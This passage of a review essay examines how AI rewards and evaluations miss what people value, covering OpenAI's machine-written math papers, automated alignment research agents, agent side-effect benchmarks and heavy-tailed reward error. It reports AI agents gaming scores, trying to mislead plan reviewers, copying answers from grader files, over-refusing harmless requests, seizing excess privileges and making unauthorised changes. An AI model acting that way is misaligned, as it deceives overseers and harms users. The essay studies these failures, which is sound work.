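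A proof that passes is correct for the statement as written in Lean, which may not be the statement mathematicians had in mind. For example, any claim about whole numbers that are both above 5 and below 3 would pass, because there are no such numbers. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* points out that people still have to assess a result's assumptions and significance. They also have to check that the result is new, because Lean accepts a correct proof whether or not someone has already published it. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But the model had only found existing solutions, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

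On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced largely by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and itself decided which results were significant enough to release. About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that results without a Lean proof may contain errors.

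Errors emerged within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, and it revised 14 more. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, whereas Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total. Some revisions changed only citations or wording, but the share of manuscripts with real errors could be higher than 2.4 per cent because independent checking has barely begun. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

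Other qualities vary widely. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI garbage, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other authors. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Such a proof may be correct, but it gives other mathematicians little to build on.

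The release cannot show whether these qualities fell as checked correctness rose, because it contains one model's output, selected by the developer, with no earlier version for comparison. The closest thing to a baseline is the August release, whose ten results all had Lean proofs. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that OpenAI helped prepare the manuscripts and takes responsibility for their correctness. If each of the 372 problems in the October release has one main result, about 156 have Lean proofs. Machine checking therefore grew in total but shrank per result, much as human review did at the software company that doubled its output. This change reflects OpenAI's decisions about what to publish, so it is not evidence about what training did to the model.

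Machine checking may soon cover much more research. OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and reported that the model took 88 hours to find the argument, while formalising and verifying it took 17. Faster checking would help with correctness, but human readers would still have to judge importance and clarity.

### Experiments with a numeric target

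*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an experiment from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviours included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and shared their results.

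The score combined three to five safety benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1. The researchers then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which is zero if any of them shows no improvement. Gains of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent cannot make up for neglecting one benchmark by excelling at the others. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly lowered performance in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

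Most of the gains held on measures that the agents had not optimised. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The selected methods also did better on almost every problem and conversation length in Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the response from 1 (safest) to 10.

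For two problems, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the ranking, and these audits show how the unoptimised measure changed as the optimised one rose.

| Method's position in the ranking | Audit score, deception | Audit score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
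| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Safety on the audit improved up to the middle of the ranking and barely improved after that. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per problem are too few to distinguish a plateau from slow improvement. The lowest-ranked deception method had a positive score even though it left the model less safe than no training would have.

The breadth of the target mattered a great deal. When agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads), the best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0 per cent of the gap on one related benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9 per cent on another.

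Some attributes not included in the score got worse. Instruction-following fell under all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Every method still passed the check, because with only 200 test prompts it could miss drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. If the changes were just noise, all ten would be falls about once in a thousand tries. Several experiments shared a base model, so the result is less unlikely than that, but the pattern still looks like modest displacement.

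A stricter check prevented a larger loss in a later experiment, where agents spent a week working on a similar set of ten problems at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The best method that passed every check had a safety score of 21.6. Another scored 48.0 but made the model refuse harmless requests more often, raising its average over-refusal rating from 1.01 to 1.87 on a ten-point scale. Of the 73 methods that failed a check, 69 failed the one for over-refusal. An agent judged only by the safety score would have had good reason to choose the less helpful model. The agents also optimised for the Petri audit in this experiment, so it was no longer an independent test.

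The research also became harder to follow as methods grew more complex over every run. Among methods from the same stage, though, complexity had little connection with a higher score. Novelty seems to have held up better. On the two problems with a direct comparison, a model judge rated the winning methods 39 and 42 out of 100 for novelty, close to the 36 and 41 it gave ideas from experienced human researchers.

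Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In two thirds of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its ranking, and none became a reported result. The true number may be higher, because the monitors were Claude models. Anthropic's models also carried out the research and judged the audits, so the favourable results need outside replication. The public code and benchmarks make that easier.

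### Papers and plans without a fixed target

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables have shifted from the expected data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for each question. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

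The agents completed all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. But both reviewers rejected the results, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The reviewers objected mainly to the reasoning. In the personas paper, the agent had studied a few hand-picked traits, and the reviewer thought the agent had chosen its methods after seeing the results. In the other paper, the agent tried several signals that failed and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, and both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

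A separate copy of the model reviewed the agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance. Its criticisms largely matched those of the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers easier to defend but less interesting and readable. The agents did not cheat in any significant way, and they gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

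This is a gap between good engineering and poor judgement, but the study can't show whether judgement got worse as engineering improved. The only comparison over time is an informal one with pilot runs of the same model without extended reasoning. The pilots had weaker literature reviews and worse writing, so these qualities improved with more reasoning, although the outside experts did not review the pilots.

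Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team already doubted that AI would soon improve itself without limit. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, though that agent did find a suitable real-world dataset. The researchers plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5, so these results may soon be out of date.

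They suggest that AI reviews could provide a training reward for research. Their experiment offers limited support, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) at Meta ran a closer test in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans. A copy of the model from before this training graded each plan against ten criteria drawn from a published paper. A criterion counted only if the relevant part of the plan followed seven general guidelines, including efficient use of money and effort. The researchers capped plans at 750 words because earlier versions had grown much longer.

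Machine-learning experts then compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 research goals.

| What the experts judged | Trained model preferred (%) |
|---|---|
| Meeting the stated requirements | 77.1 |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4 |
| Soundness | 72.5 |
| Overall usefulness | 70.0 |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7 |
| Feasibility | 36.4 |

Soundness improved along with the training score, while feasibility clearly fell. The small loss of clarity is less certain, since even the overall figure has a margin of 5.3 points either way. The guidelines covered cost and effort, so feasibility was not strictly an omitted attribute, but the grader was bad at judging it. The grader's efficiency scores rose steadily, while those from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, fell. The experts also judged the plans only on paper, and nobody carried them out, so the outcomes are predictions.

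Longer training would probably have made matters worse. After about 120 steps, the grader's scores kept rising but the stronger model's scores stopped rising with them, and the plans gained unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100, so the experts judged plans from before this divergence. They chose that stopping point using a better judge than the model they were training. The developer of the strongest model has no such judge and, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge, would need human experts instead. In their study, experts spent 225 hours on a single comparison of 100 pairs of plans.

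## Can a short list of resources cover the side effects of an open-ended agent?

Experts needed hundreds of hours to judge research plans that existed only on paper. An agent that sends messages, edits records and spends money creates far more to check, because any action can affect things its instructions don't cover. The things an agent could harm may be too many to list, but it may have to act through only a few resources, such as compute (processing power), money, time, access rights and human attention. This property, called low resource dimensionality, would make the checking manageable. Optimists hope that capping those resources would limit every harm, including the ones nobody foresaw.

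### What a cap limits

A short list of resources can cover an agent's side effects when harm grows with resource use. If one unit of a resource can do at most h units of harm, a cap of R units limits total harm to hR, however many attributes are exposed. For example, a limit of 20 outgoing messages a day means a runaway mailing can send at most 20 bad messages a day.

A limit on resources means little when a single unit can do great harm. An assistant that forwards a confidential email to the wrong person uses the same compute, money and time as one that forwards it to the right person, so a budget tight enough to prevent the mistake would also prevent the task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests agents on office work, gives a sense of how few resources a side effect needs. Its agents could take no more than 16 steps per task. In the 337 runs where they changed something without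 authorisation, they made 421 such changes, about 1.25 per run.

Access rights can prevent mistakes that use few resources, because they determine which actions are possible. An assistant that cannot email people outside the company cannot leak a document that way, however large its budget. But rights are often coarse, and an agent allowed to reply to customers can also send them the wrong reply. Human attention is a different kind of resource, since an agent can use it up with questions and people need it to notice mistakes.

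### Why coverage may fall as tools multiply

Wang and Huang argue that the number of things to check grows much faster than developers' capacity to check them. In their model, which builds on Holmstrom and Milgrom's, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N dimensions of quality, which correspond to attributes. The evaluation rewards K of these, and K is smaller than N. People give dimension i a weight of w_i, and the evaluation gives each dimension it rewards a weight of r_i. The agent then behaves as if its own weights were

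λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i for a rewarded dimension

(1 − λ)w_i for an unrewarded dimension

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent's behaviour depends on the evaluation rather than on what people really want. An agent with λ below 1 therefore still gives some weight to unrewarded dimensions, unlike the agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1.

Proposition 1 compares this agent with an ideal one that uses people's own weights. The agent never spends more effort on an unrewarded dimension than the ideal agent would, and it spends less whenever both would spend something. This is because the evaluation raises the weight of rewarded dimensions relative to the others, and with a fixed budget, extra effort on one dimension must be taken from another. Total value is therefore lower than it could be.

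Suppose there are two dimensions, each worth 1 to people, and the evaluation rewards only one of them, also with a weight of 1. Let λ be 0.5, let the quality of each dimension equal the square root of the effort spent on it, and let the total effort be 100. The ideal agent spends 50 on each dimension, for a total quality of 14.1. The real agent has weights of 1 and 0.5, so it spends 80 on the rewarded dimension and 20 on the other, for a total quality of 13.4. This 5 per cent loss is a shortfall. It is displacement only if the unrewarded dimension previously received more than 20.

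Proposition 2 adds tools, such as a calendar, a browser or a payment system. Each tool brings at least one new dimension, which is whether the agent uses it correctly. A fraction α of all pairs of tools brings another, such as whether the agent passes the output of one tool properly to the other. With T tools, there are at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions. Each check uses at least some fixed amount of the evaluation budget, so coverage falls towards zero unless the budget grows as fast as the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang doubt that budgets will keep up. Connecting one more tool takes about the same resources each time, while testing it against every existing tool takes more as the collection grows.

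The table uses illustrative values of α = 0.1 and three checks per tool.

| Tools | Dimensions | Checks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 | 30 | Full |
| 100 | 595 | 300 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 50,950 | 3,000 | 6% |

Coverage stays full up to 41 tools. At 1,000 tools, full coverage would take about 51 checks per tool.

### Does lower coverage mean more harm?

Wang and Huang also claim that distortion grows as coverage falls, so that an agent with enough tools is worse than any system with a smaller gap in coverage. They cite Proposition 1, but it establishes only that some distortion exists. Under their own formula, distortion can shrink as coverage falls. In the square-root example with many equally valuable dimensions and a weight of 1 on every check, the agent loses 5.1 per cent of the best available value with 100 tools but only 2.4 per cent with 1,000. This is because when the evaluation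 covers very little, the agent divides nearly all its effort among the uncovered dimensions in the right proportions.

The result reverses if the reward's total weight always equals the total value of all the dimensions, because that weight is then concentrated on the few dimensions the reward covers. The loss is then 10 per cent with 100 tools and 55 per cent with 1,000. Falling coverage is therefore dangerous if training pushes ever harder on the part that developers measure, and they can't tell whether it does from the coverage figure alone.

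Coverage also counts every dimension equally. Suppose that at 1,000 tools each single-tool dimension is worth 1 and each of the 49,950 dimensions from pairs is worth 0.001. Developers who check the most valuable dimensions first then cover 95 per cent of the value by checking 6 per cent of the dimensions. The proposition requires interacting pairs to create new dimensions that matter, but doesn't establish how much they matter.

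Keeping α constant is a strong assumption too. With α = 0.1, the average tool in a collection of 1,000 interacts with about 100 others. If no tool interacts with more than 20 others, there are at most 11 dimensions per tool, and 11 checks per tool cover everything, however many tools there are. Wang and Huang rule out α = 0 because, they argue, combining tools would then be pointless, but a combination can be useful even if each tool works with only a few others.

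The model also assumes that effort on one dimension never improves another. But an agent that reads a record carefully before editing it may complete more tasks and do less damage. Wang and Huang accept that such complementarity would weaken the distortion, but they expect some distortion to remain as long as the complementarity is imperfect. This matches the earlier coding example, where complementarity reduced the shortfall without removing it.

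Wang and Huang are less convincing in their reply to the objection that a developer might replace thousands of separate checks with one overall judgement of everything the agent did. They answer that a single score provides only one dimension of feedback, so K = 1 and coverage is almost nil. This changes the meaning of K, which in their formula is the number of dimensions that the evaluation rewards. A score equal to the true objective is also a single number, but an agent that maximises it weights every dimension correctly, with no distortion. In the two-dimension example, rewarding the sum of both qualities leads the agent to allocate 50 to each.

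Reinforcement learning usually reduces an attempt to one number, even when the score comes from a 30-item rubric. A judge should therefore be assessed by whether its score changes by about the right amount when each attribute changes, not by how many outputs it produces. Real judges often fail this test, as the rubric experiments showed, so although a single score can work in principle, as the objection claims, it may not work in practice.

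### Has anyone tested the prediction?

Wang and Huang predict that the same model will do worse on unevaluated attributes when it has more tools. They leave testing this to future work. A test would vary the number of tools while keeping the model and tasks fixed, and nobody appears to have published one that measures side effects.

*When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) comes close in design. It asks six models 500 questions that they can answer without help, once with no tool and once with a related but unnecessary one. With the tool, the combined answer rate fell from 98.2 to 63.5 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4 to 23.4 per cent while using the tool in only 7.8 per cent of trials, so just having a tool available can change behaviour. But the experiment only compares zero tools with one, and the damage is to the task itself, which an ordinary evaluation would detect. One sentence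 of instructions also recovered up to 45.6 percentage points.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares models with and without tools in 1,500 generated scenarios. Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, never gave advice that broke the rules when it could only write text. With tools, it attempted or made prohibited transfers in 63 per cent of baseline scenarios and 85 per cent of ambiguous ones. A model without tools cannot make a transfer, so some of this contrast is built into the design. The comparison is good evidence that a model whose text follows the rules may still break them when it can act, but it doesn't show how much difference a tenth or hundredth tool would make.

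*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses the theory to forecast distortion. It multiplies an attribute's estimated distortion by log₂(2^T/(T + 1) + 1), where T is the number of tools, and caps the result at 1. With ten tools the multiplier is 6.6, so any initial estimate above about 0.15 reaches the cap. In the coverage example, ten tools left no gap. The library's documentation describes the multiplier as a heuristic, and its forecasts are not evidence for the theory.

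### Penalising change without listing harms

If harms to many attributes have a common effect, a designer could penalise that effect without listing the attributes. In the ideal case, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse in their Proposition 2, the agent leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. If the proxy is true utility with those attributes held at their starting levels, every gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility.

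This guarantee can eliminate the entire benefit. The recommendation platform started with diversity and well-being at 7 each, which used 98 of its budget of 100. With both held at 7, revenue and engagement cannot both rise above their starting levels of 1, and utility stays at 16. Allowing some displacement would have raised it to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also point out that keeping a large and unknown set of attributes constant is itself difficult.

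Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried a practical substitute called attainable utility preservation. It penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals, known as auxiliary goals. With n auxiliary goals, action a in state s earns

R(s, a) − (β/n) × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|

R is the ordinary reward and β sets the size of the penalty. Q_i is the future reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i after the action. Wrecking a machine changes what the agent can achieve on many goals, so the penalty is large even if nobody thought to protect the machine. The penalty for moving a crate is small because the agent can move it back.

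Turner and his co-authors tested the penalty in SafeLife, a game in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones, but green cells don't affect its reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. The penalty used a single auxiliary goal, which was to make large a number that a small neural network computed from the screen. The network had learned to compress the screen into that one number from 100,000 frames of random play.

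| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

One goal unrelated to green cells thus prevented between a quarter and almost three quarters of the damage to them. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes many goals harder at once, so the loss shows up in almost any one of them. If this were true in general, only a few things would need to be monitored, even where the number of possible harms is huge.

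The experiment supports that idea less than it first appears to. SafeLife's score covers only one kind of damage, so it cannot show that one auxiliary goal protects many different attributes. The goal also wasn't fully random, because the network had learned something about the game. A random formula in its place cut side effects by 48 per cent in the task with yellow cells but did little in the others. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than using one, which surprised the researchers. They found that more complex auxiliary goals were harder to learn, and a badly learned goal makes a poor penalty. When they raised β far enough, the agent stopped moving.

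A simpler penalty on every change to the grid protected green cells at least as well in some of the tasks where nothing else moved. In the task where yellow cells appeared at random, an agent with that penalty usually earned no reward. Offices and software systems resemble this task because they keep changing whether or not the agent acts.

The method may also miss some important harms in an office. An assistant that emails a confidential file to a stranger can still do nearly everything it could before, so the penalty for the leak might be tiny. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that distant effects may not appear in the agent's auxiliary values.

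### How often current agents cause side effects

*Task Success Is Not Enough* offers the most detailed recent measurements. Its benchmark, SABench, has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each of 11 models attempted each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. The requests were harmless, but the researchers built a trap into each task. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, and the thread contains two emails from Alice with the same subject. The agent should ask which one the user means.

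The models completed 89.2 per cent of tasks and made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2 per cent of runs. In half of those runs, a change was visible outside the workspace. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of unauthorised changes, at 5.5 per cent, and Qwen 3.5 Plus the highest, at 25.9 per cent.

Models that complete more tasks don't consistently do more damage. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both completed about 88 per cent of tasks, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5 per cent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 per cent. Across all 11 models, the correlation between completion and unauthorised changes is only 0.07 in the published results. This is evidence against side effects being simply an unavoidable result of getting work done.

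The benchmark also varies how a task's records relate to one another, which is relevant to Wang and Huang's assumption about pairs of tools. The paper reports that linked records roughly double the rate of unauthorised changes. Readers can calculate the figure for clear requests alone from its published rates.

| Records in the task | All requests (%) | Ambiguous requests (%) | Clear requests (%) |
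|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly isolated | 9.4 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| Shared with people outside | 11.0 | 16.7 | 9.1 |
| Linked across tools | 21.0 | 62.2 | 6.9 |
| Linked in a series or thread | 22.1 | 76.1 | 8.5 |

The whole increase came from ambiguous requests. When the user's meaning was clear, agents did no worse with linked records than with isolated ones. Links across tools were also no riskier than links within a series of meetings or an email thread. In this setting, uncertainty about what the user wants predicts side effects much better than the number of tool pairs would. But the models all had the same tools, so these results don't show what happens when an agent gets more tools.

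SABench measures whether an agent's changes were permitted, not whether they were harmful. An extra comment on a support ticket counts as a violation even if colleagues find it useful. Three people reviewed a sample of changes and reached a clear majority on 78 of them, agreeing with the benchmark on 72 of those. The tasks contain deliberate traps, so the rate of 15.2 per cent does not estimate how often violations would occur in ordinary work. The paper's rate of 12.8 per cent for successful runs includes every run on an ambiguous task, because those tasks have no goal to fail and count as successes automatically. Among successful runs on clear requests, the rate was 4.1 per cent.

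### Listing what is allowed

SABench's checking method suggests an answer to Wang and Huang's cost argument. The researchers listed the changes that the user had authorised, plus minor bookkeeping, and a program flagged every other change, so nobody had to write a test for each possible harm. Such a list grows with the task rather than with the number of ways to go wrong, so it can cover side effects that nobody anticipated.

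Access rights can enforce a list like this before any damage occurs. Agents seem unlikely to restrict themselves. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested 11 models and found that most of them often chose tools with more access than the task required, and did so more often after a tool had failed. External restrictions look more promising in the experiments reported in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026). Some agents cheated, for example by copying answers from a file meant only for the grader. Simple changes to the environment, including removing access to such files, cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7 per cent, and agents completed just as many tasks.

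Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models built from the same base. The model whose later training relied on reinforcement learning exploited the tasks in 13.9 per cent of runs, while the other did so in 0.6 per cent. Their training differed in other ways too, but the gap suggests that stronger optimisation can make agents more likely to use whatever access they have.

A list of permitted actions cannot prevent harm from an action it permits. *SEAM* (2026) consists of such cases, in which an agent can recognise a hazard, such as an allergy or a drug interaction, only by combining two harmless facts from different screens. A dinner order may be exactly what the user authorised and still contain something a guest cannot eat. These are interaction effects of the kind Wang and Huang describe, and limits on money or time would not prevent them.

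Other benchmarks find similar problems in agents that operate a computer through its screen. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) gives agents harmless instructions whose harmful results become apparent only during the task. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) repeatedly adjusts ordinary computer tasks, keeping them realistic and harmless, until an agent does something seriously unsafe. It finds such behaviour in several frontier agents. Because the method searches for failures, it does not show how common they are.

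Catching these cases requires judging the whole run. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends a separate review of everything the agent did, because the writer of a rubric cannot list every way a task might go wrong. One review can look for many kinds of harm at once, and the work involved depends on the length of the run, not on how many pairs of tools the agent could have used. But the reviewer may overlook harms that nobody told it to look for.

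The remaining option is to ask a person before acting. In a follow-up with 115 SABench tasks, asking for confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 per cent in three models. It also lowered task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points, and each question took some of the user's attention.

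## Is the error in the reward light-tailed?

Even a score that covers every relevant attribute may overrate some outputs, and a system that looks for the highest scores will tend to find those outputs. Many rewards probably have light-tailed error, which makes large overestimates very rare. However, this protects people only if the error is also independent of true value, and it often isn't.

### What a very high score implies

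Let an output's score be S = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the error. Assume for now that V and X are independent. Optimisation favours outputs with a high S, so we need to know the average V among outputs with a given high score.

If V and X both follow a standard normal distribution, which has a variance of 1, then on average half of any score is true value, so a score of 10 implies a true value of 5. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal errors, in which the share of true value equals the variance of V divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variance of the error is 4 instead, the share falls to one fifth. The average true value then rises more slowly with the score, but it keeps rising however high the score gets.

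Suppose the error follows a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which resembles a normal distribution in the middle but has heavy tails. The chance of an error larger than x falls roughly as 1/x³, so an error twice as large is only about eight times as rare.

| Score | Expected true value with normal error | Expected true value with Student-t error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
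| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.1 |

With the heavy-tailed Student-t error, true value peaks at a score of about 3 and then falls back towards the average of 0. An output that scores 10 is far more likely to have an ordinary true value and a very large error than a true value of 5 and an error of 5, because a true value of 5 is extremely rare. About one output in 900 scores above 10 with Student-t error, compared with about one in a trillion with normal error.

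Error with exactly exponential tails is a borderline case that counts as light-tailed but doesn't allow unlimited gains in true value. If the error follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1, the expected true value levels off at 1 however high the score goes, because beyond a certain point any further increase in score is just error.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove similar results for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. They assume that true value has an upper limit and is independent of the error. As N grows, the true value of the chosen answer approaches that limit if the error is normal, levels off below it if the error is Laplace, and returns to the average of a random answer if the error is heavy-tailed.

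### When a penalty for drifting fails

Developers who train on a learned reward often penalise the model for drifting from the base model, the version that existed before this training. The hope is that the reward is accurate for outputs similar to those of the base model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

where P(x) is the probability that the trained model produces output x, and Q(x) is the probability that the base model does. For each output, the logarithm measures how much more likely the output has become, and the formula averages this over the trained model's outputs. If the two models behave identically, the divergence is 0. If the trained model produces only the better half of the base model's outputs, each twice as often as before, it is log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

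Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty can fail completely when the error is heavy-tailed. However high the target reward and however small the limit on KL divergence, some model reaches the target within the limit. If true value is light-tailed, any gain in true value that such models make over the base model shrinks to zero as the divergence approaches zero.

The proof works by moving a little probability to outputs with enormous scores. Under the Student-t distribution above, about one output in 900 million scores over 1,000. A model that produces such outputs 0.5 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 7.5 with a KL divergence of only 0.07. If five in a million of its outputs instead score over a million, it gets the same gain with a divergence of 0.00014. With a standard normal score, that gain would need a divergence of at least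 28. The penalty therefore restrains the model when the tails are light, but is close to zero when they are heavy.

Kwa and colleagues' positive result needs stronger assumptions. If true value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then the expected true value of the best model under the penalty grows without limit as the developer weakens the penalty. They prove a parallel result for selecting outputs above a score threshold, but it requires the error's tail to shrink faster than any exponential, which excludes Laplace-distributed error.

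The negative theorem shows that bad models exist, but it doesn't show that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that reward and divergence may well both keep growing, which could let true value grow too. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed level. They argue that once the average reward is large, making a model's rare exploits more extreme raises the reward more than improving its ordinary answers does.

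### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, then used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normally distributed, except for an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens.

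Random sampling seldom reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring sequences with an algorithm designed to attack language models. The highest-scoring sequence it found was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and would raise average reward by less than 0.03. In the heavy-tailed example, by contrast, a small KL divergence is enough for a large gain in reward.

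These 2024 results are reassuring about two fairly small models, but they describe the tail of the score, so the tail of the error has to be inferred. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and Kwa and colleagues note that future rewards could have heavier tails.

Gui and colleagues tested this more directly in 2026 by checking whether the highest-scoring answers were correct. They used published data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct more often than average. The six exceptions all involved MBPP+, a set of short Python problems.

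The six failures in 65 were all on code, where nearly half of the 13 reward models failed. For three of these models, choosing the highest-scoring program was worse than choosing at random. With 32 programs to choose from, the share of correct choices was 7.6 percentage points below random for Nemotron-340B, 16.5 for Starling-7B and 17.1 for InternLM2-7B. A reward model can therefore fail even if it is large, like Nemotron-340B, or belongs to the Starling family, in which the earlier study had found mostly light tails.

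This kind of failure is hard to predict from the shape of the scores alone. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes a method that estimates a tail for each question from the scores of its candidate answers, then adjusts how cautiously to select among them. Gui and colleagues couldn't compare their approach with that method under the same conditions. But when they tried to predict failures from the spread of the top scores, their predictions were no better than chance. Checking the top answers against known results predicted failures very well, and so did the reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

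Their test covers only a short range of optimisation, since choosing the best of 32 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 2.5 nats. A heavy tail can start to reduce true value at a much larger divergence. In one of their simulations, the error followed a Student-t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is technically heavy-tailed. True value was still rising at 512 samples, although the theory implies that it must eventually return to the average. Finding no problem at one level of optimisation therefore doesn't establish that a much stronger optimiser would be safe.

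### Why a capped score does not settle the matter

Scores from pass/fail tests and rubrics cannot exceed 1. If true value also lies between 0 and 1, no output can be overrated by more than 1, so the error is bounded and therefore light-tailed. Without that assumption about true value, the cap on scores does not guarantee a light-tailed error.

Capped rewards meet only the part of the condition about tails. The cap makes the error depend on true value. An output with a true value of 1 cannot be overrated, while a worthless one can be overrated by a full point, so the largest overestimates can occur only among the worst outputs.

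Suppose a coding agent makes 1,000 attempts at a task. Ten solve it honestly, with a score and a true value of 1. Forty exploit the tests, with a score of 1 and a true value of 0. The other 950 fail honestly, with a score of 0 but a true value of 0.3, because a partial solution is still useful. The average true value is 0.295 across all attempts but 0.2 among those with the top score. Selecting the top-scoring attempts therefore lowers the average true value, even though no error is larger than 1. If exploits also do damage, their true value is below 0 and the loss is greater.

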